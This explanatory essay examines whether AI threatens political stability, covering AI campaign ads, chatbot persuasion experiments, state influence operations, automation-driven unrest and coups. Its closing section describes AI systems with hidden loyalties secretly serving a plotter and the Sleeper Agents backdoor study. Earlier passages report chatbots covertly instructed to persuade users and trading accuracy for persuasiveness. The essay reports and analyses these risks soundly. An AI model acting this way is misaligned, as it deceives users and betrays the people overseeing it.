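These ads would be hard to sort into Kapoor and Narayanan's two categories. Probably nobody believed that Talarico really sang in a dress for Citizens for Sanity. Paxton's ad was more misleading, because a viewer could easily mistake the altered words for a real recording. But campaigns have long quoted opponents out of context. Without AI, they would probably have attacked Talarico over the same remarks with on-screen text and an actor's voice, instead of making him appear to say the words himself.

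### Did the ads change votes?

Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes heavy Republican losses nationwide and cites party strategists who say campaigns are still learning how to use AI.

An election result is poor evidence about the effect of an ad, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the fakes. He might have won by more, or by less if the ads annoyed people. The party that bought most of the ads may also have lost for reasons unrelated to them. Political scientist Sarah Kreps told Axios that Paxton may have taken an unnecessary risk, because both left and right distrust AI.

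Polls would not settle the matter either. Suppose the ads lowered Talarico's support by half a percentage point. To detect that with the usual margin of error, researchers would need to compare about 80,000 people who had seen the ads with 80,000 similar people who had not. A typical state poll interviews about 1,000. So the lack of a visible effect means only that the ads did not transform the election, and few people would have expected them to, since they were 1% of the advertising. To rule out an effect large enough to matter, researchers would need a more precise study, such as an experiment in which a campaign shows its AI ads only in randomly chosen districts.

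Some sponsors may have wanted donations and followers rather than votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* explicitly speculates, based on one mayoral campaign, that such videos bring these in because they spread mainly among online influencers who already support the candidate.

### What chatbots can do in an experiment

An ad is a fixed message. A chatbot can answer objections, and the evidence that this changes minds is much stronger.

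The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), consisted of three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. In the treatment group, the model was instructed to argue for a particular side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

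The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people almost 12 points on the scale compared with the control group. This is an average shift in agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides, since someone who moves from 80 to 68 still agrees. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained, or roughly four points out of an initial ten.

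Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model persuasive. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average, which lends little support to the popular fear of messages tailored to each voter's psychology. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Training specifically for persuasion could matter more. In one method, the chatbot sent whichever of at least 12 possible replies a second model predicted would change the participant's mind most. This raised the effect of a small free model, which can run on a laptop, from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial model, so a campaign or a foreign government doesn't need a leading AI company's cooperation to build a persuasive chatbot.

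Models were most persuasive when told to give people facts and evidence. This instruction worked 27% better than telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. With it, the strongest model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with another AI system whose claim counts they had compared with those of professional fact-checkers. This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones, since a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of true ones. But a campaign that chooses its chatbot for persuasiveness would tend to get a less truthful one, even if nobody on its staff wanted to lie.

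AI has since moved further ahead of people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now beats expert persuaders in written conversation.

### Why an experimental effect may not reach an election

Participants in these experiments agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which most voters never do. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Most of the political questions people do ask chatbots are factual, such as the date of the vote.

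A company that runs a chatbot could try to get around this by slipping arguments into other conversations. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball, and people noticed immediately. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a subtler version would work. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, once the users were familiar with it, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

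- One group got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A second group got an ordinary chatbot.
- A third group got the ordinary chatbot and then, after eight weeks, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

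The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen it because it connects to everyday topics such as jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. Adding an economic news story and suggested topics to the service raised the share to 60%. Low exposure can't fully explain the small effect. Even if the entire effect came from those 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations per person, so a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than an argument.

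This is better evidence than any available on the AI ads, because the experiment had a control group and was precise enough to rule out a large effect on opinions. Its estimate for the hypothetical vote was less precise, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. An effect in the upper half of that range would decide many close races. However, Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have firm views, and changing someone's choice of party should be harder.

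They conclude that a company wanting real influence would have to persuade openly, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. The second point has some support. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them, and reports penalties both for persuasion and for the use of AI.

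A chatbot can strongly influence the people who talk to it and still have little effect on the total vote. Suppose a campaign's chatbot wins over 10% of the voters who talk to it, 5% of voters do so, and 40% of the effect lasts until election day. The campaign gains 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.2% of the vote. If its opponents run an equally good chatbot, most of that gain disappears. But 0.2% of six million votes is 12,000, and George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537. Persuasive AI could decide an election that close, but so could other small factors, such as rain or a badly designed ballot.

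The 5% figure is the most likely to change. If people come to rely on AI for advice about everything, including politics, the 2025 experiments will be a better guide to elections than they are now.

### Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

Governments that interfere in other countries' politics have less reason to worry about annoying users. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two such operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to create their personas and write articles. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes almost 100 stories that the operators aimed at small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories seemed authentic enough for legitimate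 outlets to publish.

The Russian operation depended more on people. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in October 2026 that the operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents.

In both cases people chose the targets and the story, and used AI to do the writing. Both governments could have paid humans to write instead. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people to pose as Americans online around the 2016 election. At a hypothetical price of $200 an article, the Iranian stories would have cost about $20,000, a small sum for a state. AI probably spared both governments the trouble of finding writers who were fluent, willing and discreet. The likely effect is more campaigns, because a government could run more at once and a poorer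 group could run its first.

It is much less clear whether the campaigns worked. According to The Record, some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, while the Iranians' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. Almost everything known about both operations comes from OpenAI, which can see what its users typed but has an interest in showing that it catches abuse. Its reports will not include operators who use a free model on their own computers.

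### When people stop believing real evidence

AI fakes could also do harm without fooling anyone, because once voters know that a video may be fake, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are otherwise not very worried about AI's effect on elections, list it among the real dangers.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation kept more support when the evidence was a written report, but the excuse largely failed against video. They ran the experiments before convincing fake video was cheap to make, so the excuse may work better against video now.

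Tools for telling real content from fake are not good enough to help voters. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular AI systems between February and August 2026. The chatbots refused to endorse false claims about elections, but all the image, video and audio tools they tested produced convincing fakes, including one of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and an official-looking memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots then failed to recognise the fakes as AI-generated, even when they had produced the images themselves. Voters therefore also have little reason to trust a chatbot's answer about a genuine video.

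Simon and Altay would reply that people can still rely on sources with reputations to protect, and that a flood of fakes may make such sources more valuable. That seems right for voters who trust at least one careful news organisation and can wait days for it to check a claim. A government facing a fake video in a military crisis may have only minutes. Other voters may stop trying to work out what is true. An observer of the 2024 elections described to NPR (2024) a polluted information environment in which "people just started to give up".

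AI could therefore plausibly do added harm by making people distrust genuine evidence, even though fakes are easy to make without it. Nobody has measured how large this harm is. It still requires a politician who is willing to lie, so here too AI amplifies human dishonesty. Leaders already in office also have ways of keeping power that don't depend on persuading anyone.

The greatest danger would come after a close vote, when the loser could present fake footage of fraud and dismiss real footage of an honest count. Paper ballots are a good defence because officials can recount them in front of both parties, whatever is circulating online, but a recount can't make a losing candidate accept the result. Georgia recounted about five million ballots by hand in November 2020, and Trump continued to say he had won the state.

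## Machines, lost work and unrest

New technology can also cause unrest by taking away people's work. The best-measured case began in August 1830, when farm workers in Kent, in south-east England, started destroying threshing machines. By 1832, more than 3,000 riots had broken out across 45 counties. Rioters burned farm property, attacked local officials and sent threatening letters signed in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

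### Threshing machines and winter wages

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Farm labourers did it by hand, and it kept many of them employed through the winter, when farms had little other work. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, cite an estimate that threshing provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income.

The Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but farmers bought few until machines became cheaper and more reliable after about 1810. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one ten times. In a policy brief quoted by Conversable Economist (2019), Caprettini and Voth say that the machines finished in weeks a job that used to take months. Women and boys did much of the work that remained. Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment in 1834 at 7.6% where machines had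 spread and 5.5% elsewhere. (These figures are probably the increase over summer, because the average winter rate in their data is 12.8%.)

Labourers had other reasons to be angry. The harvest had been poor, and landowners had fenced off common land where villagers used to keep animals. News of revolutions in France and Belgium added to the excitement. In *Kill the machines* (American Economic Association, 2020), Voth compares the start of the riots to that of a wildfire.

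### Separating cause from correlation

Nobody kept a register of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one. Most of these advertisements announced the sale or lease of a farm, or listed a manufacturer's customers. The researchers added machines mentioned in Board of Agriculture surveys, and took the riots from a list that historians had compiled from court records and newspapers. They then counted the machines and riots in each of 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

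A simple comparison like this can mislead. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Or some local condition, such as large farms with badly paid workers, may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that influenced where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with riots, and they chose soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. The clay was there long before threshing machines, so farmers' fear of riots could not have affected it.

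After adjusting for region, population density and other local differences, a parish where all the soil was heavy could expect 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, one machine led to about 6.5 extra riots (0.214 divided by 0.033).

That looks far too high, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots, probably because most machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had a published advertisement for one. If the records include about one machine in nine, each recorded machine stands for nine real ones, and each real machine led to roughly 0.7 riots. The correction is crude, but the result is more plausible.

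Soil could also have affected riots in other ways, for instance because wheat farms depended more on winter labourers. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy soil had no clear relationship with spending on the poor, the share of farm workers or earlier unrest. This is reassuring, but they found only 679 incidents between 1758 and 1829, too few for a strong test of the link between soil and earlier unrest.

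About 90% of the parishes that rioted had no recorded threshing machine. Many must have had one that was not recorded, and workers also rioted over low wages and church taxes. England would probably have had some unrest in 1830 without these machines, but less of it.

### From lost wages to riots

Losing work is more likely to lead to unrest when workers have no other work to turn to. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, where a labourer could more easily move to a factory town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the farther half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

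When a machine takes over a skilled job, workers can also lose status, because their skill can come to look worthless. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites research by Gidron and Hall in which a perceived loss of social standing predicted support for the radical right better than material circumstances did.

Angry people also need a target. Everyone in the village knew the farmer whose barn held the threshing machine. But a customer-service agent in Manila may lose a job because a bank in Ohio bought software from a company in California, without anyone having decided to harm the agent. Veilleux-Lepage calls this an "accountability gap" and argues that people may redirect their anger towards whatever is visible, such as executives, local politicians or data centres. Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan (2024) note in *Does automation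 increase support for the far right?* that many people blame other causes, such as immigration, for jobs lost to automation.

Workers then have to act together. In 1830, riots were more common in more densely populated parishes and in places closer to the village where the first riot broke out, which suggests that the unrest spread between neighbours. Call-centre staff who work from home would find it harder to gather a crowd, although they can organise online.

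The last step depends on employers and the state. The British government sent in the army, and its courts passed 252 death sentences, 19 of which were carried out. In 1834 a court sentenced six Dorset farm labourers to transportation to Australia for swearing a secret oath in what was in effect a trade union. But the rioters partly got what they wanted. The riots helped to bring about political reform, and an earlier working paper by Caprettini and Voth, *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in the areas where there had been riots.

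This was severe, but it was not a revolution or a civil war. The rioters are not known to have killed anyone, so the episode would fall far below the Political Instability Task Force's threshold of 1,000 deaths.

### Robots and votes in Europe

Workers in modern democracies have a safer way to protest, which is to vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, examined voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's exposure to robots, they estimated which occupations that person would probably have had, based on the person's characteristics and the jobs that similar people held before robots spread. They didn't rely on current jobs because a welder who had lost a factory job to a robot and now drove a van would look unaffected. They then combined these estimates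 with how easily each occupation could be automated and how fast the country was installing robots.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where Anelli and two colleagues worked. This is a large difference, because such parties averaged only about 5% of the vote in the sample. It remained after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status. Exposure also raised support for the radical left, but by much less.

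Fear of losing a job may affect elections more than actually losing one. Jacobs and colleagues describe a study of Germany, Switzerland and Britain by Thomas Kurer, in which people who lost or left routine jobs became less likely to vote, while those who stayed in such jobs were more likely to turn to the populist right.

Voting for a radical-right party is connected to instability indirectly. A vote for a legal party is not itself instability, and a protest vote may well prevent a riot. But Anelli and colleagues describe radical-right parties as often impatient with representative institutions, and if such a party wins power and weakens the courts or tilts later elections, democracy erodes. Their study does not test whether automation has ever led to such erosion.

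### Has AI reduced employment?

Call centres are a good place to look for job losses from AI, because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide call-centre employment in October 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after never doing so between 2009 and 2024. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in line with other office jobs. Since the release of ChatGPT, they have stalled or declined while other office jobs have kept growing.

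This comparison makes a general economic slump an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out causes specific to call centres, such as customers changing bookings in an app instead of phoning. Some American jobs also probably moved to the Philippines rather than being replaced by chatbots. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites official American figures of 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 now, a fall of 3.7%. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that Philippine contact centres and related outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, though these numbers come from the industry's own association and include other office work. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, describes rapid growth in call centres overseas.

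The wider evidence is mixed. The Straits Times summarises three assessments from 2026. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement was still limited. Stanford researchers found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because companies were hiring fewer of them. The researchers call their results descriptive, so they do not claim that AI was the cause. After removing the effects of shocks that hit whole companies, such as a bad year for sales, Bagnoli (2026) found that employment in exposed jobs declined by similar amounts in the United States and Europe. This makes it more plausible that AI had an effect, though other changes could still have hit the same occupations.

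These findings are compatible if employers cut jobs mostly by not replacing people who leave. Contact Center Pipeline puts yearly staff turnover in American contact centres at 30% to 45%. Suppose 35 of every 100 workers leave each year. If AI reduces the number needed from 100 to 90, the employer hires 25 people instead of 35 and dismisses nobody. Employment falls by 10%, but openings fall by 29%, and most of that loss falls on people looking for their first job. According to Jacobs and colleagues, routine jobs in Britain also declined during earlier automation mainly because fewer people entered them.

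Job losses of this kind draw little protest, because people who were never hired have no former colleagues to march with and may never learn that AI was the reason.

### Political reactions to AI at work

People can resent AI before it affects their own jobs. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) describes experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who saw AI presented as replacing jobs reported less trust in democracy than those who saw it presented as creating jobs. They were also less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. Participants answered soon after seeing a single message, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

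Evidence on how AI affects voting is mixed. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* finds that in 26 European countries, people in occupations exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right. In the United States, Brookings cites work showing that counties with more job advertisements for AI skills tend to vote more Democratic. These findings may differ partly because "exposure" can mean either that AI threatens a job or that it makes the worker more valuable. Results also depend on the survey question. *What is Work For?* (2026), which surveyed about 5,700 people in four countries, found different results when it asked about people's expectations for their own job than when it asked about AI's harm to their industry. It is too early to assume that office workers will react to AI as factory workers reacted to robots.

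### Attacks on AI companies and data centres

Violence over AI has already begun, but the known motives have little to do with lost jobs. On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Veilleux-Lepage reports that he was carrying a list of AI executives and investors and had written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

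In September, vandals ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to "burn the data centers", according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026). Their motive is not clear from the slogan. According to *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, the attack took place in Montreal and one of two damaged sites belonged to Mila, Quebec's AI research institute.

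Opposition to data centres is much broader than these attacks, and most of it is peaceful. Residents object to higher electricity prices and heavy use of water, while most of the profits go elsewhere. Still, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests at public meetings. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* cautions that the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco don't prove that a unified movement exists.

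Hundreds of millions of people worry about AI, but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone. Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges the objection that widespread grievance therefore explains very little about who becomes violent, but replies that grievance is a necessary condition and that only a few people go through the other steps towards violence. That may be right, but a condition shared by so many people can't help the police much or be used to forecast how many attacks there will be.

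Veilleux-Lepage also distinguishes between AI creating a grievance, sharpening an existing one, and giving scattered discontent a common target. Lost work is an old grievance that AI may sharpen by extending it to lawyers, programmers and others whose education used to protect them. Complaints about data centres resemble older disputes over power stations and pipelines, though AI has greatly increased the number of places with a data centre.

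Fear of extinction by AI is the clearest new grievance, because it depends on the prospect of advanced AI. Violence by people who hate technology in general is older. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sent bombs to scientists and others over 17 years. HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* points out that AI companies' leaders now talk publicly about extinction and mass unemployment. Leaders who believe the danger is real could hardly stop talking about it, and their silence would leave the public less able to demand safeguards.

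### Does AI move too fast for institutions?

Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI has a "tempo problem". ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, but governments take years to change labour law, schools and welfare systems. People harmed in the meantime may conclude that peaceful complaint is useless, and some may turn to violence.

The Swing riots only partly support this. They broke out 44 years after Meikle's invention and about 20 years after farmers began buying machines in larger numbers. The authorities had decades to protect labourers' winter income but failed to do so. Slow change can therefore also cause unrest if those in power don't respond or the people harmed have no vote.

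The number of users is also a poor measure of how fast jobs disappear. Veilleux-Lepage cites a survey in which 78% of organisations used AI in 2024, up from 55% a year earlier, but call-centre employment has fallen by about 2% a year since its peak. A better warning sign is whether employers are cutting jobs faster than people leave them. In the earlier example, if AI reduced the workers needed from 100 to 50 in a year, turnover would remove only 35, so the company would have to stop hiring and dismiss 15 people. Few occupations seem to have reached that point by late 2026. But the models improve every few months, so today's pace is weak evidence about the pace in 2028.

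Governments can also act quickly when they want to. In March 2020, the US Congress approved cash payments to most households and larger unemployment benefits within about two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency over COVID-19. But the pandemic was obvious to everyone, while economists still disagree about whether there is any unusual loss of jobs from AI.

The political channels are also open. Fortune (2026) cites a survey in which 53% of Republicans and 73% of independents wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. James Talarico made stricter rules for data centres part of his Senate campaign in Texas. However, Veilleux-Lepage cites reporting that OpenAI supported a campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. If voters keep choosing regulation and companies keep blocking it, the argument that these channels are closed will become much stronger.

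### Sharing the gains

AI also makes people more productive, and the gains could pay to help those who lose work. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which support workers with an AI assistant solved 15% more customer problems per hour, and the least experienced workers benefited most. Employment can grow if higher productivity lowers prices and this attracts enough new customers, but otherwise companies need fewer people to do the same work.

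Augusta University's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution, Artificial Intelligence and Domestic Conflict* warns that unmanaged disruption could increase the risk of civil conflict. This is a hypothesis based on existing literature and ten interviews with experts, but there is better evidence that managing disruption helps prevent unrest. Jacobs and colleagues describe a study by Halikiopoulou and Vlandas, who found that rising unemployment in Europe did not increase support for the far right where unemployment benefits were high and workers had strong legal protection. Caprettini and Voth similarly suggest on an LSE blog that governments should consider welfare and alternative employment instead of slowing technology down.

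An invented example shows what this would cost. A company replaces 20 workers, each paid $10,000 a year, with software that costs $50,000 a year, so it saves $150,000 a year. Paying the workers 70% of their old wages for six months would cost $70,000, a little under half of the first year's saving. If they needed a full year to find work, it would cost $140,000, leaving only $10,000 of the saving. Compensation is affordable when new jobs are easy to find. Easy access to new jobs also kept English parishes near factory towns calmer.

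Money may not be enough to make up for work lost to automation. The political scientist Jane Gingrich, quoted by Jacobs and colleagues, argues that compensation works less well for automation than it once did for foreign competition, because workers can lose status as well as income. Retraining helps restore status only if it leads to a job that people respect. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of former call-centre workers who changed roles in middle-income countries moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, which paid more. Half moved into other service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

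When an American bank replaces agents in Manila with software, the savings appear in its US accounts, where the Philippine government can't tax them to support the people who lost their jobs. No English parish faced this problem in 1830. The countries that most need to pay for a safety net may receive the smallest share of the gains.

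## Coups and the need for willing soldiers

Whether unrest brings down a government often depends on the army. In 1830 the British army helped put down the Swing riots. In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit refused to shoot protesters and joined them, and three days later its colonel announced that he had taken power. Anyone who wants to seize a state by force needs some soldiers who will help and many more who will stand aside. Advanced AI could reduce the need for both.

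### How often coups happen and succeed

Powell and Thyne's dataset covers open, illegal attempts from inside the state to remove its leader. *Coups and regimes*, which uses this dataset, counts 491 attempts from 1950 to 2024, or about one for every 25 country-years. Of these, 245 succeeded. Successful coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed attempts in Benin and Niger have since brought the totals to roughly 495 attempts and 247 successes. Powell and Thyne added the Niger attempt only tentatively and warn that substantial revisions to the whole dataset are coming.

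Other researchers count more coups but find similar odds. John Joseph Chin, who leads the Colpus dataset team, reports 601 attempts since 1946, of which 299 succeeded (*Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted to the Sahel Region*, allAfrica). These even odds apply only to plots that reached an open attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* also lists 281 conspiracies that never got that far. When these are included, 41% of its 1,161 cases succeeded. The true share must be lower because many conspiracies never become known.

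Most of the recent coups took place in Africa. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven there between 2020 and 2025. They cite surveys in which 66% of Africans reject military rule, but 54% would accept a takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Most of those who would accept one want the soldiers to leave soon afterwards. That used to be a reasonable hope, because from 2002 to 2020 the median coup leader held power for 22 days before transferring it. Since then, coup leaders in Chad and Gabon have held elections to confirm themselves in office, and by March 2026 none of the other takeovers had led back to civilian rule.

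### Why officers back the side they expect to win

Military strength rarely decides a coup. According to Chin, much of the army typically stays neutral until it can see who will prevail. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explained this behaviour in *Seizing Power*, a book that draws on hundreds of hours of interviews about coups in Ghana. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises the book's central idea that a coup is a coordination game. Each officer wants to do what the others do, so officers choose based on what they expect each other to do.

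Orbach (2017) recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that many of the officers told Singh their political opinions had little to do with which side they took. They thought about their own futures and their responsibility for their soldiers.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an officer loses 10 points for ending up on the losing side and gains 2 for supporting the side they prefer. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, an officer who dislikes the plotters has an expected score of 2 − 10*p* from staying loyal and −10(1 − *p*) from joining them. Joining is better for this officer when *p* is above 60%, and for an officer who likes the plotters when *p* is above 40%.

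If all the officers think the coup has a 70% chance of succeeding, they all join, including those who hate the plotters, and it succeeds. If they all think it has a 30% chance, even the plotters' friends stay away, and it fails. The officers' opinions about the government matter only when they think the chance is between 40% and 60%. A small minority can therefore take over an army that would rather keep the old government, if nobody in the majority knows how the others feel.

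This is why plotters have often gone first to the radio station, and why their announcements tend to stress that they have already won. Generals can look like winners more easily than lieutenants can, and coups led by senior officers succeed more often. In Chin's data, coups succeed 85% of the time when nobody threatens force, but less than 40% of the time when more than 1,000 people die. This doesn't prove that restraint causes success, since a coup may be bloodless because everyone already expects it to win.

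### Madagascar and Niger

The takeover in Madagascar followed this pattern closely. Young people had been protesting against President Andry Rajoelina for more than two weeks when CAPSAT, a unit of administrative and technical officers, joined them on 11 October 2025. SpaceWar reports that CAPSAT then used a video to claim command of the entire army, air force and navy, and that neither the other units nor the military command responded at first.

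Officials soon acted as though the claim were true. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, CAPSAT named a new chief of staff and the armed forces minister accepted him. The next day a sympathetic unit took over the gendarmerie, the military police force, at a ceremony attended by senior officials. Rajoelina fled. On 14 October the National Assembly impeached him, and International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025) reports that Colonel Michael Randrianirina, CAPSAT's commander, announced the takeover immediately afterwards. CAPSAT never had to defeat the rest of the army. It had also helped to put Rajoelina in power in 2009, so other officers knew that it could succeed. The protests also helped, and without them the video might have led to arrests.

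On 29 August 2026, soldiers attempting a coup in Niger attacked several sites in the capital, Niamey, and immediately met resistance from forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had taken power in a coup in 2023. Some of the attackers had been fighting jihadists in the south-west, where the army has suffered some of its heaviest losses. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that soldiers in this position bear the consequences of an unsuccessful war but have little say in how the generals run it. Soldiers had already shown their discontent in 2025, when the garrison at Termit mutinied over living conditions and supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

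The attackers broadcast no political demands, according to allAfrica's *Niger* (2026), so undecided units had little reason to think the attackers were winning. But the attack may equally have failed because of the government's defenders. Janes, a defence intelligence company, says that the presidential guard stayed loyal and that Russia's Africa Corps intervened successfully. Tchiani commanded that guard when he overthrew the elected president. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) says that the public evidence did not yet show an organised plan to seize power. If there was no such plan, this was a violent mutiny rather than a coup attempt, and Powell and Thyne may have to remove it from their list.

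Rulers who doubt the loyalty of local soldiers have brought in foreign ones for centuries, because foreigners care less about what local people think. The Russians also serve this purpose for Tchiani, but they answer to Moscow, so he now depends partly on the Russian government.

Singh's theory has critics. Orbach objects that seven of the book's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that ideology and civilians can matter more than Singh allows. In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured a major television station but still lost, because President Erdoğan used a phone to address the public and crowds surrounded the tanks. In December 2025, plotters in Benin announced victory on national television, but ADF Magazine reports that they failed after regional forces and Nigeria's air force intervened. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that a 1967 coup in Ghana collapsed when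 loyal officers arrested the plotters, even though the plotters had controlled the message.

These cases support the broader claim that a coup fails when enough people are willing to act against it, though they weaken the claim that information alone decides whether a coup succeeds.

### Seizing power with fewer people

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without winning over as many other people. Davidson explained the reasoning in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The paper raises three main concerns.

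The first is AI that is loyal to a particular leader. A president who wants to rule without limits now depends on thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers. Many of them have moral standards, and some will refuse. Such a leader needs an ideology, or at least an excuse, that supporters can accept. A leader with AI systems that follow his or her instructions would need neither. Davidson's most extreme example is an army of robots. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, which makes a military takeover very hard to organise. Davidson thinks current law might allow military robots to be programmed simply to obey the president.

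The second concern is that AI systems could have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve a government or a company while secretly serving one person. Davidson argues that not every system would have to be disloyal. If 10% were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotters could win, just as a minority of human soldiers can.

There is some evidence that hidden behaviour is hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared in the text, then do something harmful. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment demonstrates only part of the problem, because a fixed response to a cue is much simpler than loyalty to a person, which would have to guide a system through unforeseen situations.

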